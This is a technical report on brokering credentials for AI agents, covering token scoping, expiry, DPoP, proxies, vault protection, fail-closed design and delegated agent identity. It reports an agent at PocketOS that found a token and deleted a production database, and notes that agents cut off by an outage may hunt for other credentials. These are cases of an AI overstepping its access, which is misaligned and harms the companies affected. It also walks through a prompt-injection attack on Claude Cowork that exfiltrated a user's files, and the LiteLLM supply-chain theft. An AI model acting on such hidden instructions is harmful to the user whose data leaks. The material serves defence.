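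The platforms also differ in how far a broker can narrow a token. AWS accepts a session policy with the request, and the token permits only what both the policy and the underlying role allow. GitHub lets the broker limit a token to a list of up to 500 repositories and a subset of the app's permissions. Google lets the broker restrict some tokens to particular objects in its storage service, but the broker can narrow ordinary service account tokens only by OAuth scope, which names a set of APIs.

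A broker has to request a narrower token. If it leaves out the list of repositories and the permissions, GitHub issues a token that grants access to everything the app can reach. A company can therefore replace a static key with tokens that expire after an hour and still leave the agent's access as broad as before.

### What expiry limits

Suppose a company keeps 200,000 files in Google Cloud, spread evenly over 40 storage buckets, and replaces its AI agent's key to them every 90 days. A thief copies the key just after the company issues it and starts deleting 100 files a second.

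| Stolen credential | How long it works | Files it covers | Files the thief can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 129,600 minutes | 200,000 | 200,000, in 33 minutes |
| 10-minute token, same scope | 10 minutes | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| 10-minute token, one bucket | 10 minutes | 5,000 | 5,000, in 50 seconds |

Replacing the key with a token of the same scope cuts the thief's time by a factor of 12,960 but the number of deleted files by a factor of only 3.3. A thief who deletes 1,000 files a second would delete every file in 200 seconds, so the ten-minute limit would not save any files. The token for one bucket limits the loss to 5,000 files, however fast the thief deletes them.

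Expiry helps more when theft is slow or delayed. With the 90-day key, the thief could come back every day for three months and copy whatever the company added. Keys also leak into places where nobody finds them for weeks. According to Descope's *AI agent credential management*, the security company GitGuardian found nearly 29 million new secrets in code that developers published on GitHub in 2025. A ten-minute token in published code has usually expired before anyone reads it.

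A short token lifetime limits the damage from theft only if the thief can't keep copying new tokens. An agent that runs continuously for 90 days would receive 12,960 ten-minute tokens, and an attacker with lasting access to its environment could copy each one as it arrived.

Expiry would not have helped PocketOS. Its agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so a ten-minute token with the same account-wide scope would still have been valid. Hartman's draft also warns that a short-lived token can still allow significant damage, and recommends monitoring how agents use tokens after the broker issues them.

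### Revocation and Model C

A company that notices a theft can try to revoke the token, or cancel it before it expires. Revocation often takes effect late because many services save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, and a network fault can keep the revocation notice from reaching them. Hartman accepts that some delay will always remain when agents present minted tokens directly to such services, and relies mainly on short token lifetimes instead.

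Google Cloud has no way to revoke the service account tokens that Hartman's broker would mint. Under the draft, the credential delivery point should revoke a token immediately when monitoring detects something unusual. For these tokens, the delivery point could only update its own records, and Google would keep accepting the token until it expired.

Microsoft tokens can last longer, 24 to 28 hours, if both the program and the service support a feature called continuous access evaluation. Microsoft then revokes a token in near real time after events such as an administrator disabling the account. This works well but, unlike a short lifetime, relies on somebody noticing the problem.

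Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026) sets much stricter limits. When a user revokes an agent's token, the server must stop accepting it within one second and any tokens derived from it within five. This is realistic because every request passes through the server that issued the token, so that server doesn't have to notify any other service. Both time limits start only when someone requests the revocation.

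Some services issue only long-lived keys. For these, Hartman describes Model C, in which the broker gives the agent the real key and schedules its revocation for the end of the task. This is simple to build, but the agent holds the real key during the task, and if the revocation fails, the key keeps working indefinitely. Each task also needs a new key, because revoking a shared key would cut off every other program that uses it. Hartman considers Model C the weakest of the draft's three models and advises against it for new connections.

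### Proof of possession with DPoP

A copied token works until it expires or is revoked. Proof of possession makes the copy useless from the start by requiring the sender of each request to show that it also has a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines the version that Hartman uses. It is an approved internet standard, unlike Hartman's draft.

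DPoP relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. A program signs messages with the private key, which it never sends, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. It works as follows:

1. The agent's software generates a key pair.
2. It asks for a token and includes a signed message, called a proof, that contains the public key. The signature shows that it holds the matching private key.
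3. The issuer ties the token to the public key, usually by writing a fingerprint of the key into the token.
4. For every later request, the agent's software signs a new proof. This contains the address, the type of request (such as reading or sending data), the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
5. The service checks the signature, then checks that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token and that the other details match the request. It also checks that the proof is recent, and it refuses the request if any check fails.

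A thief who has only the token cannot sign a proof. Someone who also captures a proof can reuse it only for the same type of request to the same address, and only during the seconds or minutes in which the service accepts it. A service can prevent this reuse by storing the identifiers of the proofs it has received and rejecting any repeats.

The proof does not cover the body of the request. For example, an attacker who could alter a request in transit could change the text of a message the agent is sending without invalidating the proof. The encryption on the connection normally prevents this.

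DPoP gives much weaker protection if the attacker can run code in the agent's environment. Such an attacker can copy the private key along with the token if the key is in a file that the agent's shell can read. Hardware that does not export the key prevents copying, but the attacker can still sign requests with the key while the agent is running. They can also sign proofs dated in the future and take them away with the token, unless the service requires each proof to contain an unpredictable value that it supplied recently. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email does not need to run code or copy the key, because the agent's own software will sign the harmful request.

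Both the issuer and the receiving service have to support DPoP. An issuer that does not support it can return an ordinary bearer token. Its reply includes the token's type, so client software can be written to check the type and discard a bearer token.

A receiving service that doesn't support tokens tied to one holder is harder to detect. Fett and colleagues expect it to ignore the fingerprint and accept the token from anyone, like a bearer token. They point out that this makes it easier to upgrade services one at a time. But requests still succeed when the protection is missing, so a company has to test whether each service rejects a token that arrives without a proof.

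The usual issuing methods mostly produce credentials that work for anyone who has them. Google describes its service account tokens as bearer tokens, Hartman's draft describes Azure's the same way, and programs send GitHub's installation tokens as bearer tokens. AWS requires a signature on each request, but its temporary credentials include the signing secret, so a thief who copies the whole set can also sign requests.

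Google controls both ends of the exchange when agents call its own services, and it ties tokens to their holders there. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, each agent gets a certificate that lasts 24 hours, and Google ties the agent's access tokens to it by default. Google's services then reject a copied token unless the sender has the certificate's private key. For outside tools, the agent still needs an API key or an OAuth token. Within Google Cloud, calls between agents on Cloud Run, its service for hosting programs, still use tokens that aren't tied to a certificate by default, according to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*.

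### Minting or proxying first

Hartman recommends minting first, partly because a proxy adds a network hop and can fail. A proxy can also become a bottleneck when many agents use it, whereas a minting broker handles only requests for tokens. The large cloud providers already issue temporary credentials on an enormous scale.

Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, calls this order "backward" for most enterprises and argues that they should start with the proxy. DPoP would make minted tokens safe to hand out if every service checked it, but GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the great majority of tokens for online business software have no such check. Without that check, a minted token is a reusable secret inside a system that the company does not trust with secrets. Posta works for Solo, which sells this kind of gateway, but the point about DPoP is easy to confirm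 in the platforms' own documentation.

In one respect, Hartman's draft is closer to Posta's advice than it appears. Under the draft, if a service does not support DPoP, the agent should call the broker's proxy, which checks the proof and then adds the real credential. A company that followed this rule strictly would use the proxy for most services, as Posta advises. However, the draft's basic version includes neither DPoP nor the proxy; both are added at the next level. A company that starts with the basic version would give its agents bearer tokens, so Posta's criticism applies to it in full.

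Hartman's argument about network traffic depends on how often the agent reuses a token. If the agent gets a new token for every call, each call takes three exchanges (agent to broker, broker to issuer, and agent to service), compared with two through a proxy. If one token serves 50 calls, using tokens takes 52 exchanges and using the proxy takes 100. Tokens therefore save traffic only when they last longer and cover more actions, which also makes them more useful to a thief. For most agents, the proxy's extra hop adds a trivial delay.

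Minting's reliability advantage is also smaller than it first appears. Hartman lists minting as having no single point of failure, but under the draft's rules the broker issues no credentials when its policy decision point, delivery point, vault or log is unavailable. Agents can then continue only until their current tokens expire, which would be a minute at most with the 60-second tokens in Hartman's example.

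A GitHub App can mint tokens that last an hour and act as the app, which is enough for an agent that doesn't need to work under an employee's name. Posta therefore also overstates the case in writing that a company cannot mint a GitHub token from its own login system, and that the gateway has to obtain one through the user's consent in a browser and then store it. This is correct only for a token that acts as a particular user.

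A company can combine the methods by having the proxy mint the token and add it to the request. The agent then has no token to leak, and a token that leaks from the proxy or the service soon expires. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a gateway that could work this way. The gateway checks what a user has authorised an agent to do, then obtains short-lived credentials in the form each outside service accepts.

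Sweeney's protocol gives the agent a token that only Sweeney's server accepts, with a recommended lifetime of 15 minutes and a maximum of an hour. The server checks the agent's DPoP proof and then calls the outside service with a stored credential. Because the same server issues and receives the token, the token can be tied to the agent even if the outside service doesn't support DPoP. The drawback is that every call goes through the server, as with any proxy. Sweeney leaves direct calls to services for a future version.

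Posta has the better argument for services that accept only static keys or bearer tokens, which include most of the business software that agents use. Minting tokens is better suited to large transfers within one cloud platform. If an agent copies several terabytes between two storage buckets every night, a proxy might have to carry all the data, whereas a token limited to those buckets lets the agent move it directly.

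## Protecting the broker and closing the ways around it

A broker moves a company's credentials from many agents' environments into one store, so an attacker who takes over the broker may get all of them at once. Posta describes this store as a database that holds every user's GitHub token, every Slack token and every other outside credential in the company. Of the eleven threats Hartman lists, broker compromise is the only one rated critical.

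### The LiteLLM compromise

Hartman's example of this risk is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to many model providers and often holds the keys for all of them. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public site from which Python users download packages. The group had stolen a token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish there. It did not change LiteLLM's source code or break into its hosted service.

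They got the token through Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project in late February and took a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones. On March 19, TeamPCP used the remaining access to release a malicious version of Trivy.

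LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated pipeline that tests and publishes their software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains why this was enough to compromise LiteLLM. The pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a fixed version, and all the steps ran in a shared environment whose variables held long-lived publishing credentials. Trivy did not need these credentials but could read them. The attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on March 24.

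Both versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, and sent what they found to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. The code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever any Python program started, so it also affected people who had LiteLLM only because another tool had installed it. SOCRadar writes that the malware was discovered because a bug made it start so many processes that machines ran out of memory.

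According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time is more plausible because LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or 68,000 across all versions in 40 minutes. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

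Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe, because the image used fixed versions of its packages. The incident is therefore only partly an example of what Hartman warns about. A company that installed the gateway from PyPI that day could have lost the keys to all its model providers, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware read variables holding OpenAI and Anthropic keys. But the malware took whatever was on the machine, whether or not it ran a gateway. The case is stronger evidence against leaving static keys in shared environments than against keeping them in one place.

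### How much the attackers took

Hartman writes that the campaign took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Later evidence supports neither figure, and LiteLLM's notice gives no total. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153 GB archive of the stolen data, containing 433,909 files, that the security firm Hudson Rock obtained. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 captures from build machines to 2,488 company domains. SOCRadar found a seller on Telegram offering a little over 150 GB of data from several stages of the campaign.

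The attackers may have more than this. Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens* reports that they claimed to have data from hundreds of thousands of devices, which could be the source of the 500,000 figure. But a device is not a corporate identity, and people who sell stolen data have a reason to exaggerate.

Most of the data did not come through LiteLLM either. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that collection had started before March 24 for 2,085 of them (95%). The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy release. For most of the organisations, these dates rule out InfoStealers' explanation that the archive came from machines that ran the malicious LiteLLM package.

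A company appears in the data if attackers captured a file from its systems, whether or not anyone used the credentials in it. Confirmed harm is more limited. The Hacker News reports that Mercor, an AI recruiting firm, found unauthorised activity after the LiteLLM compromise. Credentials stolen through Trivy gave attackers access to the GitHub repositories of Checkmarx, a security company, and to a European Commission AWS account, from which they took about 92 GB of compressed data. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), criminals are likely to use the stolen credentials long after the first theft.

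### Separating approval from the credentials

A compromise of the scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline exposed the publishing credentials because nothing separated the two. Dholakia and Jaff have since planned separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing, with short-lived publishing credentials. Hartman applies the same idea to the broker. The policy decision point approves requests without handling any credentials. A separate credential delivery point has access to the vault but doesn't decide who gets which credential.

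An attacker who controls only the policy decision point can sign approvals but cannot read any credentials. But a signed approval causes the delivery point to issue a token to an agent, so an attacker who also controls one agent could approve all of its requests and collect the tokens. The tokens would at least be short-lived, and the broker would log each one.

Control of the delivery point is worse, because the delivery point can already fetch credentials from the vault. Hartman argues that the separation stops an attacker there from approving arbitrary requests, but the attacker can skip approval and request the credentials directly unless the vault itself checks for an approval. Separation therefore works only if something outside the delivery point's control enforces it.

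### Envelope encryption

Encryption can provide this enforcement, depending on who holds the key. Posta describes a store that uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts another:

1. When the store saves a credential, it generates a new random data key and encrypts the credential with it.
2. A master key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The store keeps the wrapped data key with the encrypted credential.
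3. To use the credential, the store has the data key unwrapped with the master key, and then decrypts the credential.

The master key only ever handles data keys, which are 32 bytes long, so it can stay in a separate service that never receives the credentials. An attacker who copies only the database gets nothing readable. What an attacker can read after taking over the store's software depends on the arrangement for the master key:

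| Master key | What an attacker in the store's software can read |
|---|---|
| In the same computing cluster as the store | Every credential, offline and without leaving a record |
| In a key management service that the store can always use | Every credential, but only through logged requests while the attacker has access |
| In a key management service that needs separate approval for each use | Credentials for requests in progress |

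Posta advises against the first arrangement for anything beyond a demonstration. With the second, the company can see the requests and cut off access, but it has to act quickly, because an attacker making 100 requests a second would read 10,000 credentials in 100 seconds.

The third arrangement takes away the store's standing permission to unwrap data keys. For each request, a separate approver checks the user's login token and a signed proof from the gateway that a request is in progress. The proof works once and expires after about 30 seconds. The approver then gives the store a short-lived permission that covers one user's credential for one service. Each data key is tied to its owner when the store saves it, so the key management service will not unwrap Bob's key with a permission for Alice.

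An attacker now needs both components, because the approver can create permissions but has no encrypted credentials to use them on, and the store has the credentials but cannot create permissions. The design delays each request and adds more code and another component to protect. Posta acknowledges that these permissions stop scaling at some point and has proposed a variant. The design closes the gap in Hartman's separation, but Posta only describes how it should behave and gives no results from attacks on it.

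### Credentials in use

A credential has to be decrypted before use, which leaves it readable in memory. Hartman requires the delivery point to overwrite the credential in memory as soon as it has used it to mint a token. The delivery point should also run without a shell and with restricted outbound connections, so that an attacker who gets in has few tools and few places to send data.

Attackers already steal credentials from memory, as when the malicious Trivy program took LiteLLM's publishing token from the memory of the build machine (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Wiping memory reduces what an attacker can find at any one moment, but it does much less against malware that stays in the broker and copies each credential as it passes. Hartman calls the exposure during minting irreducible.

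A proxy is more exposed than a minting broker because it needs the credential for every request. It can decrypt the credential each time, which adds delay, or keep it decrypted for a while, as Docker's proxy does. Even in Posta's strictest design, the store and the gateway both handle the live token. An attacker with access to either one for a month could collect a token from everyone whose agents made requests in that time.

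It is therefore worth keeping malicious code out of the broker. Fixed package versions protected LiteLLM's Docker users. PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release, and the FBI suggests seven. Either wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to scan for known vulnerabilities and install urgent updates without waiting.

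### Direct access to services

None of this matters if an agent can go around the broker. A broker at PocketOS could not have refused the agent's request to Railway, because the request would never have reached it.

The company first has to remove other credentials from the agent's reach. Hartman's draft forbids any network connection from the agent's environment to the vault, any permission to read the vault's secrets, and any access to files that hold credentials, including those for the vault. Willison (2026) lists ".vault-token" among the files that the LiteLLM malware collected. The command-line program for a popular vault keeps its login token in that file, and an attacker with the token could read whatever its owner can read in the vault.

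The company also has to block connections that bypass the broker. Hartman compares this to the problem with cloud access security brokers, which companies use to supervise employees' use of online services. Experience with those products showed that it is safer for the network to block direct connections than to rely on each device to send its traffic through the broker. The same applies to agents, because a compromised agent can't be relied on to use the broker.

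Firewall rules can block all direct connections from the agent's environment to a service, so that the agent can reach it only through the broker. Hartman also suggests changing DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, so that a service's name leads to the broker. DNS changes alone are not enough, because a program that knows the service's numeric address doesn't need to look up the name.

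Egress controls work best as an allowlist, which blocks every destination the company has not approved. The LiteLLM malware sent its data to a domain with no legitimate use, so an allowlist would have stopped that transfer, whereas a list of known bad domains would probably have missed it. But SOCRadar reports that when the transfer failed, the malware created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. Many build machines need access to GitHub, so an allowlist would often have allowed this upload.

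### Data sent through an approved domain

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system. An egress proxy restricted which domains the machine could reach, but it had to allow Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work.

Outside researchers showed that an attacker could use this exception. They placed a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's API key in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

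Keeping the user's credentials away from the agent did not stop the attack, because the attacker supplied a credential. Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen inside the machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to the server as a request from any other customer.

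Anthropic concluded that each entry in the allowlist is a capability grant, having previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Allowing a domain allows every function reachable through it, including functions the product never uses. A company that approves a domain for one purpose should therefore check what else the domain accepts, especially uploads and messages to other accounts.

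The same kind of proxy in front of Railway would have rejected the token that PocketOS's agent found. It would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware from uploading data to GitHub, because the malware used the victim's own account. To prevent that, a proxy would also have to check the action. For example, it might let an agent read the company's repositories but not create public ones.

Anthropic also observed that the established isolation software in its products had held up, but the proxy it had written itself had failed. Many credential brokers are also new software, so they deserve the same suspicion.

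### Decoy credentials and log comparison

Some attackers will get past these barriers, so Hartman's draft also includes ways to detect them. The simplest is to store a decoy credential that no program has any reason to use. If anyone requests it, the broker raises an alarm and ends the session.

Decoys are good at catching an attacker who takes everything. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 entries in a store are decoys. An attacker who reads every entry is certain to trigger the alarm, one who reads 1,000 at random has a 65% chance of triggering it, and one who reads only 10 at random has about a 1% chance. Someone who wants a particular credential and knows where it is will probably never touch a decoy. The alarm also comes too late to protect the credentials the attacker has already read, so the company has to replace them.

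A company can look for bypasses by comparing the broker's log with the logs of the outside services. Every call a service records for an agent should correspond to a credential the broker issued or a request it forwarded. A call with no matching entry means someone used a credential outside the broker. At PocketOS, this check would have flagged the deletion, though not within nine seconds. The check works only if services record which credential was used for each call and let customers read those records promptly.

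The comparison cannot detect misuse that goes through the broker, because both logs then match. Anthropic makes a similar point about prompt injection, where the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Isolation can also hide activity from a company's other security tools. Monitoring software on an employee's laptop cannot detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, though administrators can retrieve its event logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

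### When part of the broker fails

A broker that handles every credential can also stop every agent. When one of its parts fails, it can either refuse requests, which engineers call failing closed, or let them through without the missing check, which they call failing open. Hartman's draft sets these rules:

| Part that fails | What the broker does |
|---|---|
| Policy decision point, delivery point, vault or log | Issues no credentials |
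| Service that asks people for approval | Continues to approve low-risk requests automatically and denies the rest |
| Service that gives agents their identities | Starts no new sessions, but lets existing ones continue until their certificates expire |

When the vault is unavailable, the broker cannot issue credentials because it cannot fetch them. When the log is unavailable, the broker could still issue credentials, but the rule is to refuse. In general, failing open gives attackers a reason to cause failures. Here, an attacker could disable the log and then use credentials without leaving a record.

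Low-risk work can continue without the approval service because it never needed a person's approval. The company has to define low-risk work beforehand, since people will be tempted to broaden the definition during an outage. Existing sessions can continue when the identity service fails because the broker has already checked them, and their certificates last an hour by default.

Failing closed causes noticeable downtime. If the four parts in the table's first row fail independently and each works 99.9% of the time, all four work together about 99.6% of the time. New credentials would then be unavailable for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single part. Running spare copies of each part reduces the downtime without weakening any check.

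The company must also decide what the agent does during an outage. An agent that cannot get credentials from a broker may look for others, as the one at PocketOS did. It is safer for the harness to pause the task than to return the error to the model and let it look for another way. The network must also fail closed, blocking outbound traffic if the egress proxy crashes. If traffic instead goes straight to the internet, the agent can bypass the broker and its requests go unrecorded.

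The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user could do nothing. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside the machine but kept code execution inside. Claude can now help the user diagnose a failed start, while the code it writes still has to run within the machine's file and network limits.

### Emergency access

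Sometimes an outage does more harm than an unchecked request would, so Hartman's draft allows emergency ("break-glass") access. Two people must authorise it together. It skips the policy decision point but still writes to the log. It ends automatically after 30 minutes by default, and the company must review it afterwards.

This procedure helps when the policy decision point fails or wrongly refuses an urgent request. It does not help when the vault is down, because there is no credential to issue, or when the log is down, because the procedure depends on the log. For those cases, a company would need a separate emergency credential, stored offline and replaced after each use.

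Hartman also lists "fail-open under pressure" as a separate threat. When a broker outage stops agents and customers are waiting, an engineer may paste a static key into an agent's environment to get it working again. This takes a minute, but the key stays there after the broker recovers. Hartman gives no data on how often this happens and treats the remaining risk as a management problem. That seems right, because the people who can override a broker are often responsible for keeping the service running.

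An official procedure for emergency access makes such workarounds less tempting, but the draft adds one only at the level above the basic version, which already requires the broker to fail closed. If a company builds only the basic version, a broker outage stops work and leaves no approved way to continue, so engineers are likely to invent one. The company would do better to set up emergency access from the start and rehearse it. After each outage, it should also search agents' environments for new keys and compare the services' logs with the broker's to find calls that bypassed the broker.

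## Agent identity and authority passed on from people

A broker can set different limits for different agents only if each request identifies the agent making it. The request must also identify the person the agent is working for, since an assistant that looks up salaries for the finance director should not look them up for everyone else who uses it. In many companies, requests identify neither, because the agents share one account or use an employee's login.

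### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose twenty agents use the same service account to reach a customer database. The account needs every permission that any of the twenty needs, so each agent gets all of them. If one agent starts deleting records, the database's log shows only the account's name, and the company has to disable the account for all twenty agents to stop that one.

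Letting an agent use an employee's login, which security engineers call impersonation, has similar faults. The agent can do everything the employee can, the log attributes its actions to the employee, and the company has no separate account to disable.

Uber ran into this as its agents began to call one another. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes an engineer who asks an agent to deal with an alert. A second agent investigates and finds that the system is fine but the alert is badly set, and a third proposes a new threshold. The proposal appears under the third agent's name, with no link to the engineer.

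Companies share credentials among agents partly because it saves work. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, points out that people now create agents for a single chat channel or code repository, but only certain administrators can set up credentials at the outside services those agents use. In practice, nobody issues credentials for each new agent, so all the agents in an installation share one credential.

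### Proving which agent is calling

Programs had to identify themselves to one another long before AI agents existed, and they usually do it through workload identity. A workload is a running program, and SPIFFE, a widely used open standard, gives each one a unique name. An issuing server checks the hosting platform's information about the program, such as where it is running and how it was set up, and then gives it a short-lived certificate for that name. The program needs no initial password because the server uses the platform's information to identify it.

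Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which these certificates last an hour and are renewed automatically. Whenever two programs connect, each checks the other's certificate. But one program, the agent service, makes calls for several agents. Its certificate identifies only the service, so a separate token has to carry the names of the agent and the user.

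### Exchanging the user's token

The standard way to obtain such a token is token exchange, also known as RFC 8693, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define. A program hands in one token and receives another that suits the service it wants to call. Suppose Bob, an employee, asks an agent called summarizer-tech to summarise a financial report:

1. Bob logs in through the company's identity provider, the system that checks who employees are, and receives a token in Bob's name.
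2. Bob's request reaches the agent's software together with this token.
3. The software sends both Bob's token and a token that proves the agent's identity to an authorization server, which issues tokens for the company's services. It can also name the service it wants to call and the permissions it wants.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Bob. Bob's token can include a field called "may_act", which names a party that may do so.
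5. The server issues a new token that names Bob and the agent.
6. The agent's software presents the new token to the document service. The service checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, and then whether both Bob and the agent may read the report.

In Red Hat's demonstration, a proxy beside the agent service makes the exchange, so the agents' code never has to handle it. The new token is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields. Bob's might contain these:

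| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Company login server | Who issued the token |
| sub | bob | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| act | sub: summarizer-tech | The agent that is acting |
| aud | Document service | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | finance:read | What the token permits |
| exp | 10:15 | When it expires |

The standard makes the agent's token in step 3 optional. If the software leaves it out, the new token names only Bob, so the agent is impersonating him again. An authorization server may also accept exchanges from programs that have not identified themselves. Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who steals Bob's token can then trade it for others.

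Engineers also disagree about which token fields should identify the user and the agent. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) puts the agent in "sub" and the user in "act", the reverse of the standard, while Kasselman and colleagues put the user in "sub" and the agent in a different field, "client_id". Red Hat's version works as long as the same team writes the code that issues the token and the code that reads it. A document service that followed the standard would interpret the same token to mean that the user was acting for the agent.

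### The intersection rule

Token exchange records who is acting for whom, but it doesn't have to reduce permissions. The program may ask for a narrower scope, and the authorization server may impose one, but the standard requires neither. In one of the standard's examples, a token that covers orders, profile and history is exchanged for one that has the same scope and expires 50 minutes after the old one. Cancelling the old token does not generally cancel the new one.

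The company therefore needs a rule for what the new token may permit. The safe rule is the intersection, or overlap, of three sets:

Permitted actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

Red Hat's demonstration implements the first two sets. Bob belongs to the Finance and Admin departments, and summarizer-tech may read documents from Finance and Engineering. A policy engine, which serves as the policy decision point, works out the overlap for five documents. The last column adds the third set, for a task that needs only the financial report:

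| Document | Bob alone | Bob through summarizer-tech | For this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering roadmap | No | No | No |
| Q4 financial report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admin policies | Yes | No | No |
| HR guidelines | No | No | No |
| All-hands summary (public) | Yes | Yes | No |

Bob can read three documents directly, two through the agent, and one when access also depends on the task. Another agent in the demonstration, reviewer-general, may read documents from every department, but Bob still cannot use it to read the HR guidelines.

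Each set protects against a different failure. The user's permissions stop people from using a powerful agent to reach things they could not reach themselves, as the user of Hardy's compiler did with the billing file. They do not protect against a hidden instruction in an email that tells the agent to forward the company's messages, because the user is allowed to forward them, and so is an agent whose job includes sending mail. Only the third set helps there, since summarising an inbox does not require sending mail.

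The third set is also the hardest to compute. An authorization server can look up Bob's departments and the agent's permissions, but the task is usually a sentence in ordinary language. Kasselman and colleagues call the task the agent's "mission". They expect a planning step to turn it into a list of permissions before the agent asks for access, but they leave that step out of their draft. If the model does the planning after reading hostile text, the attacker can influence the list.

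Red Hat's policy engine also rejects every request that isn't made on behalf of a user. That is a sensible default for an assistant, but it rules out an agent that checks servers overnight without acting for any user. For such an agent, the company has to drop the first set and rely on the other two.

### Okta's finance-server test

Okta, which sells identity software, tested what happens when an authorization server ignores the user's permissions. *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes an MCP server for pay data with three scopes: reading one's own salary, reading everyone's, and changing anyone's. Three employees with different entitlements each made three requests through an assistant agent, each for more access than the last.

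Okta ran the requests with the agent set up in two ways. In the first, Okta registered the agent as a service app, the ordinary category for programs that call other programs, and the agent used token exchange to act for the employee. In the second, the agent had an identity of its own and used Okta's Cross-App Access, which passes a signed statement naming the employee and the agent to the finance server's authorization server. The table gives the widest access that each employee's agent obtained:

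| Employee | Entitled to | Agent as service app | Agent with its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Read own salary | Read and change all salaries | Read own salary |
| Pay planner | Read all salaries | Read and change all salaries | Read all salaries |
| Member of the CFO's office | Read and change all salaries | Read and change all salaries | Read and change all salaries |

The authorization server granted all nine requests with the service app. With the separate identity, it granted six and refused the three that exceeded the employee's entitlement. It refused those three entirely rather than granting the permitted part, so the engineer's agent had to ask again for less.

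Okta published the decoded tokens, which is better evidence than most vendors give. They show that the engineer's agent held a token for the whole salary ledger, though Okta does not show the agent reading any salaries. The finance server could still have refused a request for them if it looked up the engineer's own entitlement before answering.

Okta sells the remedy and helped write the protocol behind it, and the test makes the remedy look more necessary than it is. The over-broad tokens name the engineer as their subject, so the authorization server could have checked the engineer's group, but its policy for the service app did not do so. Red Hat's demonstration uses the same exchange standard and enforces the overlap with an open-source policy engine. The test is still a useful warning, because a company that sees the right employee's name in an exchanged token could easily assume that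 somebody has checked the employee's permissions.

Okta also compares its result to the PocketOS deletion and argues that an agent tied to its user can reach only what the user can. That limit would probably not have saved the database. Crane had been able to create a token for the whole Railway account, and so very likely had permission to delete the volume. A limit based on the agent's role or the task, which was routine work in staging, would have been more useful.

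### Chains of agents

An agent often splits a task and gives the parts to other agents. If these sub-agents use the first agent's credential, they inherit all of its access. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email might start a sub-agent to search the web. The sub-agent needs neither permission, but if it has both, an instruction hidden in a web page can make it email customer records to an attacker. Giving the sub-agent a token that covers only web searches would prevent this.

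Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* notes that the software frameworks for building agent systems typically leave developers to restrict access by hand. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF, an engineer presenting a proposal on delegation said that services cannot distinguish a sub-agent's requests from those of the agent that started it, so one compromised agent can affect the whole chain. Others at the meeting answered that a credential tied to a private key is hard to share, and that OAuth already has ways to prevent sharing. These protections help when each agent runs separately, but sub-agents that run inside the same program can all use that program's key.

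The remedy is attenuation, which means that each agent can pass on no more authority than it has. Token exchange can record the chain of agents by nesting "act" fields, with the current agent outermost. Under the standard, though, a service must base its decision only on the user and the current agent, and earlier agents are listed just for information.

This can give back access that an earlier step took away. Suppose summarizer-tech, working for Bob, asks a third agent, reviewer-ops, for a second opinion. Reviewer-ops may read documents from Engineering and Admin:

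| Whose permissions count | Departments left |
|---|---|
| Bob and summarizer-tech | Finance |
| Bob, summarizer-tech and reviewer-ops | None |
| Bob and reviewer-ops only | Admin |

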